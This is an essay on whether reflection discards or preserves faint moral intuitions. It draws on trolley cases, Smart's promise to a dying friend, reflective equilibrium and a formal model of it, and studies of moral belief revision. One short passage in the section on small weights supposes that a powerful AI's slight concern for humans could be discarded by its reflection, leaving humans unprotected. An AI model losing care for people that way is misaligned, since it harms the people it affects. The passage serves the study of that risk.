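# Whether Reflection Discards or Preserves Minor Moral Intuitions: The Human Evidence

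## What it means for a minor intuition to survive reflection

A moral intuition is a moral judgment, or a pull towards one, that a person has without inferring it from a principle. Reflection is the deliberate examination and revision of one's own values. People who reflect often find that an intuition clashes with a principle they accept, and they then have to revise or give up at least one of them. A minor intuition is one that a person feels only faintly, that covers few cases, or that connects to little else the person believes. What happens to these intuitions is especially hard to see. Some disappear, others last a lifetime, and occasionally a person keeps acting on one they have explicitly rejected.

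A woman is stranded on a desert island with a dying friend. She promises him she will give his fortune, which she controls, to a jockey club. After he dies and she is rescued, she thinks a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. She has a slight intuition that breaking it would be wrong. But she has also come to accept utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and utilitarianism implies that she should give the money to the hospital.

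Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, told this story about himself and sided with the hospital. Utilitarians usually explain the duty to keep promises by the harm that breaking them does to the person who relied on the promise and to trust in promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) lists the desert island among the cases that are hard for this explanation. The man who was promised is dead and the breach is secret, so it neither disappoints him nor damages anyone's trust.

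Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. The main rival view is deontology, which holds that people have some duties, such as keeping promises, for reasons other than the good that results.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is, which affects what could count as its survival. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. If he was right, the woman's intuition ends the moment she changes her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives a reason to doubt Lewis's view: someone who has solved a paradox and knows which statement is false often finds that it still seems true. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer to a viewer who has measured both. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, suggested that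 some moral intuitions may be persistent illusions of this kind. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, describes an influential view that an intuition is a fallible "seeming" rather than a belief. The definition at the start deliberately covers both views, since some of the human evidence records what people judge and some records what they feel.

### Weak, narrow and isolated intuitions

An intuition can be weakly felt, narrow, or poorly connected to a person's other views without being all three. The best-known example is a pair of cases about a runaway trolley.

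In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a large man. The only way to save the five is to push the man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley but he will die. Both cases trade one life for five. But when Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put versions of them to website visitors in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, 89% thought it permissible to turn the train and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man.

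People find it very hard to say what principle separates the two. Philippa Foot, the philosopher who started the discussion, answered roughly that killing is worse than letting die. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, showed why this fails. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, and one who does nothing lets five die. On Foot's principle he must therefore leave the switch alone, yet it seems that he may throw it.

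Perhaps pushing the large man off the bridge is wrong because it uses him. To test for this, Thomson considered whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. An agent at the switch could have, but one on the bridge could not, because he needs the large man's body to stop the trolley. Thomson then imagined a case in which the side track curves round to rejoin the main line and the single workman on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley by himself. The bystander now needs the workman there to save the five, but it still seemed to Thomson that the bystander may throw the switch, since an extra stretch of track can hardly make a major moral difference.

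Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reports that by 2008 Thomson despaired of solving the trolley problem and concluded that no solution was needed, because it had been a mistake to think that the bystander may turn the trolley. So in her case, long reflection removed the permission to turn and left the objection to pushing unchanged. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article that rejects her change of mind, concedes that no solution is uncontroversial.

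Ordinary respondents do no better than the philosophers. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why. They used a very lenient standard, counting a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the judgment on it. After excluding blank answers and answers that added facts to the story, they found that 70% of the remaining 330 people had not given a sufficient justification. Some wrote that it was a gut feeling. People who had read moral philosophy did slightly better, with 41% giving a sufficient justification, against 27% of the others.

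The percentages show how many people object to pushing, not how strongly each of them feels the objection. They also vary between studies. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 people. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person at the switch and 51% would do so on the footbridge, far above the 11% for the footbridge in the earlier study. The wording differed (it asked what the man in the story should do, not what he may do), and about a third of the volunteers were young, college-educated men. But in every country, people were more willing to act at the switch than on the footbridge. Philosophers treat a similar judgment, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give five others his organs, as evidence against utilitarianism, and nobody would give that much weight to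 an objection they felt only faintly.

The promise on the island is close to the opposite case. The woman feels its pull only slightly, and few people will ever face anything like it, but it connects to one of the most widely shared moral judgments, that people ought to keep their promises. An intuition can also be faint but very broad. Bedke compares a child drowning in a pond, whom a passer-by could save for five dollars' worth of shoe cleaning, with a child on the other side of the world whom a five-dollar donation would save. Many people feel a much weaker pull to help the second child, although vastly more children are in that position and the duty to help them fits easily under a general principle.

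These differences affect which minor intuitions are likely to survive reflection. A person who wants all her judgments to follow from a few principles will be inclined to reject isolated intuitions, even strong ones. Weak intuitions are more likely to be rejected by someone who distrusts her own hesitations, even when they fit well with her other judgments.

### What can become of an intuition

Philosophers mostly reflect by working back and forth between principles and judgments, revising whichever they find less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this procedure as standard practice in moral and political philosophy. Someone who keeps the principle and changes the judgment that clashed with it "bites the bullet". This decides the case at hand but leaves open what standing the old intuition has afterwards, and in the case of the woman with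 the fortune, several outcomes are possible.

She may discard the intuition. The promise then doesn't matter to her at all, and if the jockey club and the hospital would do exactly equal good with the money, she could toss a coin.

She may instead override it. The hospital gets the money, but the promise was a real consideration, outweighed by a bigger one. The British philosopher W. D. Ross built his ethics around conflicts of this sort. In Bedke's account, Ross recognised seven basic duties, including keeping promises and doing good, and each is binding as far as it goes (the usual term is "pro tanto"). When two duties conflict, a person has to judge without a formula which is weightier, and the outweighed duty keeps its weight in later conflicts.

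Ross also turned the intuition about promises into a principle with the same standing as the duty to do good. He thought that ordinary people keep a promise because they made it, not because keeping it does the most good. The principle of double effect similarly expresses intuitions about the trolley cases. It holds that harming someone for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the means. An intuition is less likely to be discarded once it becomes a principle, although a weightier duty can still override it.

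Or she may keep the promise and admit that she cannot say why. Stanley and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment from 2000 in which Jonathan Haidt's group told participants a story of incest that harmed nobody. Participants condemned the incest and cited harm as their reason. After the experimenter rejected those reasons, most participants still condemned it while admitting that they had no adequate justification. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. It shows that an intuition can survive an interview as an unexplained exception, but an interview is a much milder test than years of trying to build a consistent view.

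The last possibility, and the easiest to miss, is that she may reinterpret the intuition, so that it keeps its name but requires something different of her. Smart did this with the whole of everyday morality. On his view, "keep your promises" is a rule of thumb, useful because people miscalculate when they are in a hurry and calculate in their own favour when they have something to gain. A man deciding whether to divorce, for example, will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underrate the harm to his children, so he does better to trust the common rule. But someone who has calculated correctly, and is sure of it, has no reason to follow the rule when breaking it does more good. Smart called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". He still recommended that people keep their promises nearly always, but he no longer accepted that having promised is itself a reason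 to do so.

### Why small weights matter when the cost is small

Let *w* be the weight the promise has for the woman, and *c* the good she gives up by keeping it. She keeps the promise when *w* is greater than *c*. If she has discarded the intuition, *w* is zero, and if she has only overridden it, *w* is above zero but less than *c*. On the island *c* is large, so the hospital gets the money in either case, and an observer could not tell which had happened.

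If the friend had asked only that the gift to the hospital carry his name, *c* would be almost zero. A woman who gives the promise even a minute weight would add the name, while one who has discarded the intuition would have no reason to. A tiny weight therefore makes very little difference in a hard conflict but may decide an easy one.

Cases where little is lost by keeping the promise do not distinguish all the outcomes, though. Smart listed several effects of breaking his promise, including a slight weakening of his own habit of keeping promises and the strain he would feel whenever anyone asked what the dead man had wanted. When *c* is near zero, even these small effects are enough to favor keeping the promise. A utilitarian who gives the promise no weight in itself would then add the name too, and would disagree with Ross only if the side effects also disappeared.

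The same reasoning explains why some people who think about advanced AI care what reflection does to minor human intuitions. A very powerful AI might have only a slight concern for humans, and sparing them might take a tiny share of its resources. That concern could be enough to save them if it keeps any weight after reflection, but it might not protect them at all if reflection discards it or changes what it requires. Researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka have disagreed about which to expect.

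### Belief, feeling, behaviour and spending

An intuition can survive in what a person says she believes, what she feels, what she does, or how much money, time or effort she spends, and it can survive in some of these while being absent from others. Smart believed that he ought to give the fortune to the hospital, so the intuition that he should keep his promise had not survived in his stated belief. Yet he expected that lying about the promise afterwards would go "very much against the grain", and he was "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. He attributed keeping it to moral habit, which he thought irrelevant to what he ought to do. If his forecast about himself was right, the intuition would still have decided what he did.

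Stated belief shifts with the way a researcher asks about it, though it looks like the easiest of these to measure. Hauser and colleagues also used a subtler pair of cases, in which the agent throws a switch both times and the only difference is whether harming one man is the means of saving five or a side effect. Among people answering their first case, 56% allowed the harm as a means and 72% allowed it as a side effect. This gap implies that at least 16% of people would answer the two cases differently if they met each one fresh. Yet only 5.8% of those who saw both cases in one sitting did so. The researchers suspected that people gave identical answers because the two stories were so similar and came one after the other. They then wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases, and about twenty weeks after the first answer, 33% of the 207 who replied drew the distinction. That figure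 somewhat overstates how common the intuition is, since the researchers had contacted only people whose first answer already fitted the pattern. Even so, a slight intuition can disappear from a person's answers when she sees that they ought to match, and it may still be there some months later.

Hauser and colleagues said explicitly that they were studying judgment, not conduct, and most laboratory work on moral dilemmas has the same limit. Behaviour shows which consideration a person acted on in a given case. Spending comes closer to showing how much weight they give an intuition, because it shows how much money they will give up for it. Someone can sincerely believe that a distant child matters as much as the one in the pond, feel a pang at the charity's appeal, and still keep the five dollars, while a neighbour who thinks such appeals sentimental may have been giving every month for years.

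## How reflective equilibrium decides which judgments are kept

The practice of adjusting principles and judgments to each other goes back to a 1955 passage about logic by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) starts from this passage. Goodman asked what justifies a rule of deduction, and answered that people justify rules by checking them against the inferences they accept, and justify inferences by checking them against the rules. He admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle harmless because people can revise both rules and inferences. They amend a rule if it would license an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

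Which judgments are kept depends on what people refuse to give up. When a faint intuition conflicts with a firmly held rule, people usually give up the intuition, simply because they mind losing it less.

The political philosopher John Rawls brought the procedure into ethics. In 1951 he was already looking for principles to account for people's considered moral judgments as a whole. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he cited Goodman's passage and coined the term "reflective equilibrium".

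### Which judgments count at the start

Rawls began from considered judgments rather than from everything a person happens to think. People make considered judgments when they are able to judge well, are in a position to do so, and want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The woman who promised her dying friend's fortune to the jockey club could meet all these conditions once she was safely home.

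But Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgments that they make with hesitation or little confidence. Her intuition about the promise is slight, so she could drop it under this rule before comparing it with any principle. The rule does not exclude strong intuitions, however narrow or isolated they may be.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that someone who wants to describe her moral sense defeats her purpose by leaving parts of it out. If she has little confidence in a judgment, she will probably reject it later, but that is no reason to exclude it from the start. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who still feels some appeal in equality and liberty, without much confidence or a clear idea of what they involve. If he excludes his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones that reflection might have strengthened. A judgment can be faint simply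 because nothing else in a person's outlook has supported it so far. David Lewis let in every opinion, firm or not, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also defends the method without Rawls's filter.

Judgments that pass the filter remain open to revision. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance and racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points" that a theory has to fit for now but that a person may still change her mind about. Philosophers disagree about whether a judgment should get any extra weight because the person already held it. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a weak presumption in their favour, because people can always make their beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, since someone may adopt the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche and reject much of what she believed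 before.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls described this version but preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Norman Daniels worked out the wide version in 1979. He added background theories, such as theories about what a person is or what role morality plays in society, and required that the judgments, principles and theories all fit together.

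Daniels also required the background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose someone defends the objection to pushing the large man off the footbridge with a theory about what it means to use a person. If she accepts the theory only because it condemns the push, she has merely restated her objection. The theory would support the objection if it also explained what is wrong with fraud and forced labour.

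Whether an isolated intuition survives wide equilibrium is therefore uncertain, because the additional theories might support it or count against it. Nobody can consider every theory, as Rawls acknowledged, so whether a person keeps the intuition depends partly on which theories they have come across.

### A model that a computer can run

These descriptions don't specify how much misfit a person should tolerate, or when a simpler theory is worth losing a judgment. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model that specifies both numerically.

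An agent in the model has a set of commitments, C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, T, which contains the sentences that serve as her principles. The sentences in both sets come from a fixed pool that contains each sentence and its negation, and the modeller specifies which sentences imply which. The theory has to be consistent. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but the agent never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her starting commitments are C₀.

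Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how good her position is. N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

*Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The agent incurs one penalty point for every commitment that her theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 points for every consequence of the theory that she has not accepted. If these add up to *a*, then

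A = 1 − (a / N)²

*Systematicity* rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. For a theory with *p* principles that implies *m* sentences, counting the principles themselves,

S = 1 − ((p − 1) / m)²

*Faithfulness* measures how far the agent has stayed with her starting commitments. If she has dropped or reversed *f* of them, then

F = 1 − (f / N)²

She may add new commitments without any loss of faithfulness. The "achievement function" combines the scores:

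Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights αA, αS and αF express how much the agent cares about each aim. Each weight is zero or more, and they add up to 1.

She then revises in two alternating steps. She picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory. She breaks ties at random and repeats the steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many positions.

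A position with the highest possible Z is a global optimum. If its theory also implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, it is called a full reflective equilibrium. An agent in that state has no unexplained exceptions, since every intuition she still holds either follows from a principle or has become one.

### What happens to a judgment that nothing supports

Case D, one of the paper's examples, contains a judgment of this isolated kind. The pool has seven sentences, s1 to s7. The principle s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. A rival principle, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. The agent starts out accepting s3, s4, s5, the negation of s6, and s7. All of these except s7 follow from s1. Only s2 would explain s7, but s2 contradicts her commitments to s4 and the negation of s6.

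The paper gives the sentences no content, but one can imagine a man whose moral judgments nearly all follow from a principle about what people owe each other. He also feels it would be wrong to cut down a certain very old tree that nobody would miss. His principle has nothing to do with trees, so it neither permits nor forbids cutting this one down.

With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent ends up with s1 as her only principle, accepts everything it implies, and drops s7. Beisbart and colleagues report this result but don't score the alternatives, so the comparison below is a separate calculation using the formulas in their appendix.

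| What the agent does with s7 | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Cost | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 1 | 1 | 48/49 | αF/49 | 0.9980 |
| Keeps it as an exception | 48/49 | 1 | 1 | αA/49 | 0.9929 |
| Makes it a second principle | 1 | 48/49 | 1 | αS/49 | 0.9888 |

In each row one score loses (1/7)², or 1/49, so only the weights matter. Dropping s7 lowers the total score least because faithfulness has the smallest weight. A lone intuition like this one survives in the best position only if faithfulness outweighs account or systematicity. It stays as an exception if faithfulness outweighs account, and as a principle if faithfulness outweighs systematicity.

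The agent drops s7 even though it contradicts nothing she believes. The account measure deducts the same full point whether the theory contradicts a commitment or only leaves it unexplained. A contradicted intuition is still at a slight disadvantage, because the agent cannot add it as a second principle without making the theory inconsistent.

She also gives up s7 gradually. By the same formulas, she first adopts s1 and s7 together as principles. She hasn't yet accepted s1 as a commitment, so a theory without s7 would fit her commitments badly, and because misfit is squared, each further misfit counts heavily against a theory. Once she has accepted everything that follows from the two principles, the fit is perfect and she can move to a simpler theory. She removes s7 from the theory but keeps it as an exception, then drops the exception in the next step. Depending on when someone questioned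 her, she might have held s7 as a basic principle, as an unexplained conviction, or not at all.

If account weighs more than systematicity, the agent adopts s7 as a second principle and keeps it, because removing it from the theory would lower her score. A position without s7 may score higher overall, but she adjusts her theory and her commitments separately and would have to change both at once to reach it. Piecemeal reflection can therefore preserve an intuition that a more thorough reasoner with the same aims would give up.

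Dropping s7 doesn't erase its influence completely, either. Faithfulness is always measured against C₀, so if two final positions are otherwise equally good, the one that includes s7 scores higher. This puts s7 between a discarded intuition and an overridden one. In practice, the remaining weight may never help the agent, because she consults only her current commitments when she chooses a theory.

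### Why several isolated intuitions fare differently

One might expect an agent who drops one isolated intuition to drop three for the same reason. The model gives a different result. Suppose that the pool contained two more unconnected sentences, s8 and s9, and that the agent started out accepting them along with s7. The following figures are again a separate calculation, using the paper's weights. With nine sentences, the costs are:

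| Dropped | Kept as exceptions | Cost × 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 3.15 |

She does best by dropping two intuitions and keeping one. Because the model squares the penalties, dropping the first intuition adds 0.10 to her total penalty, the second adds 0.30 and the third adds 0.50. Making a first exception adds 0.35, which is more than the second dismissal but less than the third. Nothing distinguishes the three intuitions, so the one she keeps is chosen at random.

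Freivogel defends squaring by arguing that small departures from the ideal should matter less than large ones. That is plausible, and many people do seem comfortable with one or two convictions they can't explain. But the effect depends entirely on this choice. If the penalties are linear (1 − x in place of 1 − x²), each dismissal adds the same penalty as the last. The penalty is then 0.30/9 for dropping all three and 0.55/9 for keeping one, so the agent drops all three.

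Finding a common principle helps isolated intuitions much more. If the pool had a tenth sentence that implied s7, s8 and s9, the agent could adopt it as a second principle and keep all three with a penalty of 0.55/100, compared with 0.75/100 for the next best option. With only two intuitions to rescue, adding the principle would not lower the penalty. Ross's duties and the principle of double effect similarly give a single reason for real intuitions that would otherwise need separate justifications.

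These numbers concern isolated intuitions. The model weights every commitment equally, however strongly a person feels it, so a deep conviction and a passing qualm have the same chance of being kept. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this as an obvious limitation and say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. They left them out to keep the number of adjustable settings low.

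### Does the method only tidy up prejudices?

Long before anyone had a formal model, critics complained that reflective equilibrium changes too little. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued in 1974 that Rawls treated considered judgments as fixed points that a theory had to match. Richard Brandt thought the procedure was only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call this the garbage-in, garbage-out objection. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that Rawls's conditions would not exclude even the judgment that killing at random is morally required, if someone made it calmly, sincerely and confidently.

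Singer's version of the objection seems to rest on a misreading of Rawls, whose fixed points were only provisional. Brandt's version is harder to answer, because people who are free to revise their prejudices may still have no reason to if those prejudices already fit together.

Defenders usually reply by appealing to wide equilibrium. Freivogel discusses a gambler who bets on 23 at roulette because it hasn't come up for a long time, and who believes the general principle that an outcome becomes likelier the longer it hasn't occurred. His bets and his principle fit each other, but both are mistaken. Once he takes probability theory into account, he would have to overturn a well-established branch of mathematics to keep the principle, which is far harder than giving it up.

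This reply works because probability theory is so secure. Ethics has few background theories with that standing, so a person who believes in random killing might hold background theories that support his belief. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon therefore made the more modest claim that granting that someone has carried out the search conscientiously does not commit anyone else to accepting his conclusions, or even to thinking him justified in holding them. Other people can look at where his starting points and later choices differ from theirs, and ask who chose better. Scanlon's answer saves the method from endorsing random killing, but it also concedes much of Singer's point, because it implies that fitting one's judgments together is not enough to justify them.

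Critics worry that conservatism lets bad judgments survive, but it also protects harmless minor ones. Freivogel describes a deliberately unambitious procedure he calls "streamlining". The agent looks among her own commitments for the smallest set that implies all the others, treats that set as her theory, and gives something up only if her commitments contradict each other. In case D, the five commitments are consistent and none implies another, so she would turn all five into principles. Her theory would explain almost nothing, but she would keep s7, the judgment that protects the old tree.

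In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the model of Beisbart and colleagues with two such baselines. One was streamlining, and the other left consistent commitments alone and gave up one at random if they were inconsistent. He ran 11,250 simulations and looked at how far agents moved from their starting points, whether they kept inconsistencies, and how simple their theories became. The model clearly outperformed the conservative baselines only under some weights, and it generally did well when account and systematicity weighed a lot. Freivogel concludes that the method need not be too conservative. But a lone intuition also tends to disappear under those weights, so a person cannot fully answer the charge of conservatism without putting her minor intuitions at risk.

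Ignoring the starting point altogether would not help either. Freivogel proved that if faithfulness has no weight, any single consistent principle together with its consequences is a global optimum, whatever the agent believed at first. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had made a similar point informally, arguing that without some conservatism, a person would reduce her beliefs to the single thought that all is one. Baumberger and Brun describe a position in equilibrium as stable between a "conservative" pull from initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from the aims of inquiry. The conservative pull protects prejudices, but it also ensures that the resulting theory is still about morality.

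### People who start in the same place

Two people who start with the same judgments can end up with different ones. In the paper's case C, the agent starts by accepting s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which s1 and s2 explain equally well. If she settles on s1, she drops s7 and reverses her view of s6. If she settles on s2, she drops s3 and reverses her view of s4. Both outcomes are full equilibria with the same score, and a random choice early on determines which one she reaches. People may also differ in how they bring principles and cases into line, so they can reach different results from each other even if each person would always reach the same result when repeating the process.

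Rawls left open whether there is a single equilibrium even for one person. Scanlon accepted that two conflicting positions might be equally justified, but he saw this as pluralism, not as a reason to think that every position is acceptable. If one person gives up a minor intuition on reflection, that is therefore weak evidence that the intuition was mistaken, because another equally careful person might have kept it.

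Different versions of the model also give different results. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four of them, combining squared or linear penalties with agents that either searched all the options at each step or changed one sentence at a time. No version was best overall, and performance depended heavily on the weights, the starting commitments and the connections between sentences. Their *Summary* describes a "tipping line" in the linear versions. The best positions contain no unexplained commitments if account outweighs faithfulness, and keep every starting commitment if faithfulness outweighs account. The squared versions allow compromises, such as keeping one intuition out of three.

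All these simulations are much smaller than real moral thinking. The largest pools that Freivogel and Cacean used had nine sentences and their negations, whereas a published reconstruction of Thomson's reasoning about the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. Considering every possible set of commitments on that topic would mean comparing about 850 billion sets at a single step, so real people must be searching only a small part of the options. This makes them more likely to stop early and keep some intuitions that a complete search would remove.

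### Who sets the weights

Beisbart and colleagues present their weights as an example and leave open where weights should come from. If the weights are part of the method itself, philosophers could look for the values that give the most plausible results. But someone has to judge which results are plausible, and a person who values her unexplained convictions will judge differently from one who finds them embarrassing. The right weights might also vary with the topic. Simplicity may matter less in ethics than in logic, for example, because there is less reason to expect a few principles to cover all of ethics.

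Alternatively, each person may set her own weights. The paper points out that the model could then describe many more of the ways people actually change their minds, because an observer could choose the weights to fit whatever happened. The method would also provide much less guidance. Suppose two people start with the judgments in case D and both give systematicity a weight of 0.5. One gives faithfulness 0.3 and account 0.2, and he keeps his feeling about the old tree as an exception. The other gives faithfulness 0.2 and account 0.3, and loses the feeling within a few steps. Both have followed the rules correctly, and no rule requires either of them to adopt the other's weights.

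## Experiments on people whose principles and intuitions conflict

In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the weights determine whether an agent revises a principle or gives up a judgment that conflicts with it. Psychologists have studied whether real people revise the principle or the judgment, and whether training in philosophy makes a difference. Their studies last from a few minutes to a few months.

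### A principle meets a counterexample

Most people agree, many of them strongly, that in a life-or-death situation one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Nearly everyone also thinks that a surgeon must not take one person's organs to save five dying patients. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested how thinking about the surgeon case affects people's agreement with the principle.

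In the experiment, 195 people recruited online each judged six short stories. One group's last story was the transplant case, and the other group's had nothing to do with morality. Both groups then used a slider to rate their agreement with the principle and with five other statements that disguised the purpose of the study. About six hours later, 67 of the participants came back, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

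People who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less. The gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations straight after the story and 0.59 six hours later, conventionally medium to large effects. A second experiment, with 117 people who finished both parts, gave the same result. It also included two groups who saw the principle only after the delay. If we compared a random person from each of these two groups, the one who had not read about the surgeon would rate the principle higher 67% of the time (50% would mean no effect). So the story lowered agreement even among people who were not asked about the principle when they read it.

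About two thirds of the people in each experiment did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Horne and colleagues did not measure agreement before people read the stories, so they had to infer the change from the difference between groups. They also acknowledge that "whatever means necessary" is ambiguous. Someone who had pictured a daring rescue and then read about the surgeon may only have realised that the sentence covers more than she had meant to accept.

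In *Concrete over Abstract* (2023), Philipp Schoenegger and Ben Grodeck studied these conflicts in population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go. The 543 participants endorsed general principles and then judged specific cases that might contradict them. The researchers showed them any contradiction and let them change the principle, change their judgment of the case, or leave the conflict alone. Participants were significantly more likely to change the principle.

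However, reflection sometimes weakens the first reaction to a case. In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people would add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare. Participants' preference for the population with the better total welfare became stronger when they were prompted to reflect. Reflection weakened the intuition about averages here, but perhaps only in favour of another intuition, that more suffering makes a world worse.

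### How firmly people hold what they say they believe

People may give up principles easily because they adjust them to fit whatever they have just decided. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016) defend a theory of this kind in *Deontological Coherence*. They draw on earlier experiments in which Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a lawsuit about a message on an internet forum. Participants had already rated general claims relevant to the dispute, such as whether a forum is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. By the time they reached a verdict, they had shifted their ratings to favour the claims that supported it. If the same thing happened in the transplant experiments, people lowered their agreement with the principle to match a verdict they had never seriously doubted.

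Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to show how loosely people can hold a stated view. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard, about either general moral principles or current controversies. As participants turned the page, a glued slip of paper came away, reversing the meaning of two statements they had already rated. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain their answers. At least one reversed answer was accepted by 69% of participants as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. People with strong views noticed the reversals more often, but they still missed about a third of them even when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

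People corrected the reversals at similar rates for principles (44%) and concrete issues (50%), which suggests they weren't much vaguer about principles. So they probably didn't favor their judgment about the surgeon over the principle of saving the most lives just because the principle was abstract. The objection to the surgeon is unusually strong, though, and people might have favored the principle over a weaker or more contested judgment.

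### A semester of moral philosophy

In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through an introductory course at Princeton and compared them with 62 who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated controversial practices such as eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. The analysis covers the twelve practices that the course discussed. For each practice, students also rated how confident they were and how far their judgment was based on deliberation and on intuition or emotion. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

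The course students' views moved an average of 0.26 points more than the control students' views. Compared with the control group, they also came to report more deliberation (0.58 points), more confidence (0.34 points) and less reliance on intuition (0.23 points). Of these, only less reliance on intuition predicted whether a student's views changed. Students who reported deliberating more became surer of their opinions but were no more likely to revise them.

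On average, a student's view moved only 0.04 points further for each point by which their reliance on intuition fell. The largest changes came from students who at first based a judgment almost entirely on intuition and by the end hardly relied on intuition at all. Such a judgment has few connections to a person's other beliefs. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments for and against each practice gave these students a reason to doubt their intuitions.

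It is less clear that doubting their intuitions caused students to change their views. A student might give up meat because of an argument and only then report that her view no longer rests on intuition. Oktar and colleagues tried to influence reliance on intuition directly by having half of the class reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgment. This made little detectable difference, which they attributed to an ineffective exercise or too small a sample. They also did not ask whether the old reaction had gone away, and a student who says that her view of animal testing no longer rests on emotion may still wince at a photograph of a laboratory.

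### Why the two results differ

In the transplant experiments, people kept the intuition and agreed less with the principle, while the students who changed their views in the philosophy course mostly came to trust intuition less. These results are compatible, partly because the researchers measured different things. Horne and colleagues measured agreement with a principle after people judged a case on which hardly anyone disagrees. Oktar and colleagues measured verdicts on questions that many people disagree about, and did not ask about principles.

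The participants also received different reasons for doubt. The story about the surgeon gives people a reason to doubt the principle but not their reaction to the story. A philosophy course also gives them arguments against the reaction. Both results would be expected if people revise whichever belief they have come to trust less. An intuition would then be at risk when someone offers a plausible reason to distrust it, and fairly safe when it only contradicts a general statement.

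This explanation fits the findings, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people the same conflict with and without arguments against the intuition. Neither study examined weak intuitions separately. Oktar and colleagues suspect that students with weak initial views may have kept them because the arguments on the two sides balanced out. If so, a weak intuition could last through a course because nobody argued specifically against it.

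### Order effects among philosophers

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman changed the order in which professional philosophers and other people read pairs of cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers have thought about conflicts between principles and intuitions for years.

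*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read the switch case and a second case, in which the agent either pushes a person in front of a runaway boxcar or drops him there through a trapdoor. The share who rated switching and pushing as equally good or bad was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when pushing came first.

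Most of this difference came from the switch case. On a scale where 7 means "extremely morally bad", people rated it 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The average rating for pushing changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. So when people brought the two judgments closer together, they mainly adjusted the more lenient and less settled one. Thomson changed her mind about the trolley in the same direction.

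Philosophers were no less affected by the order of the cases than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. The order also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

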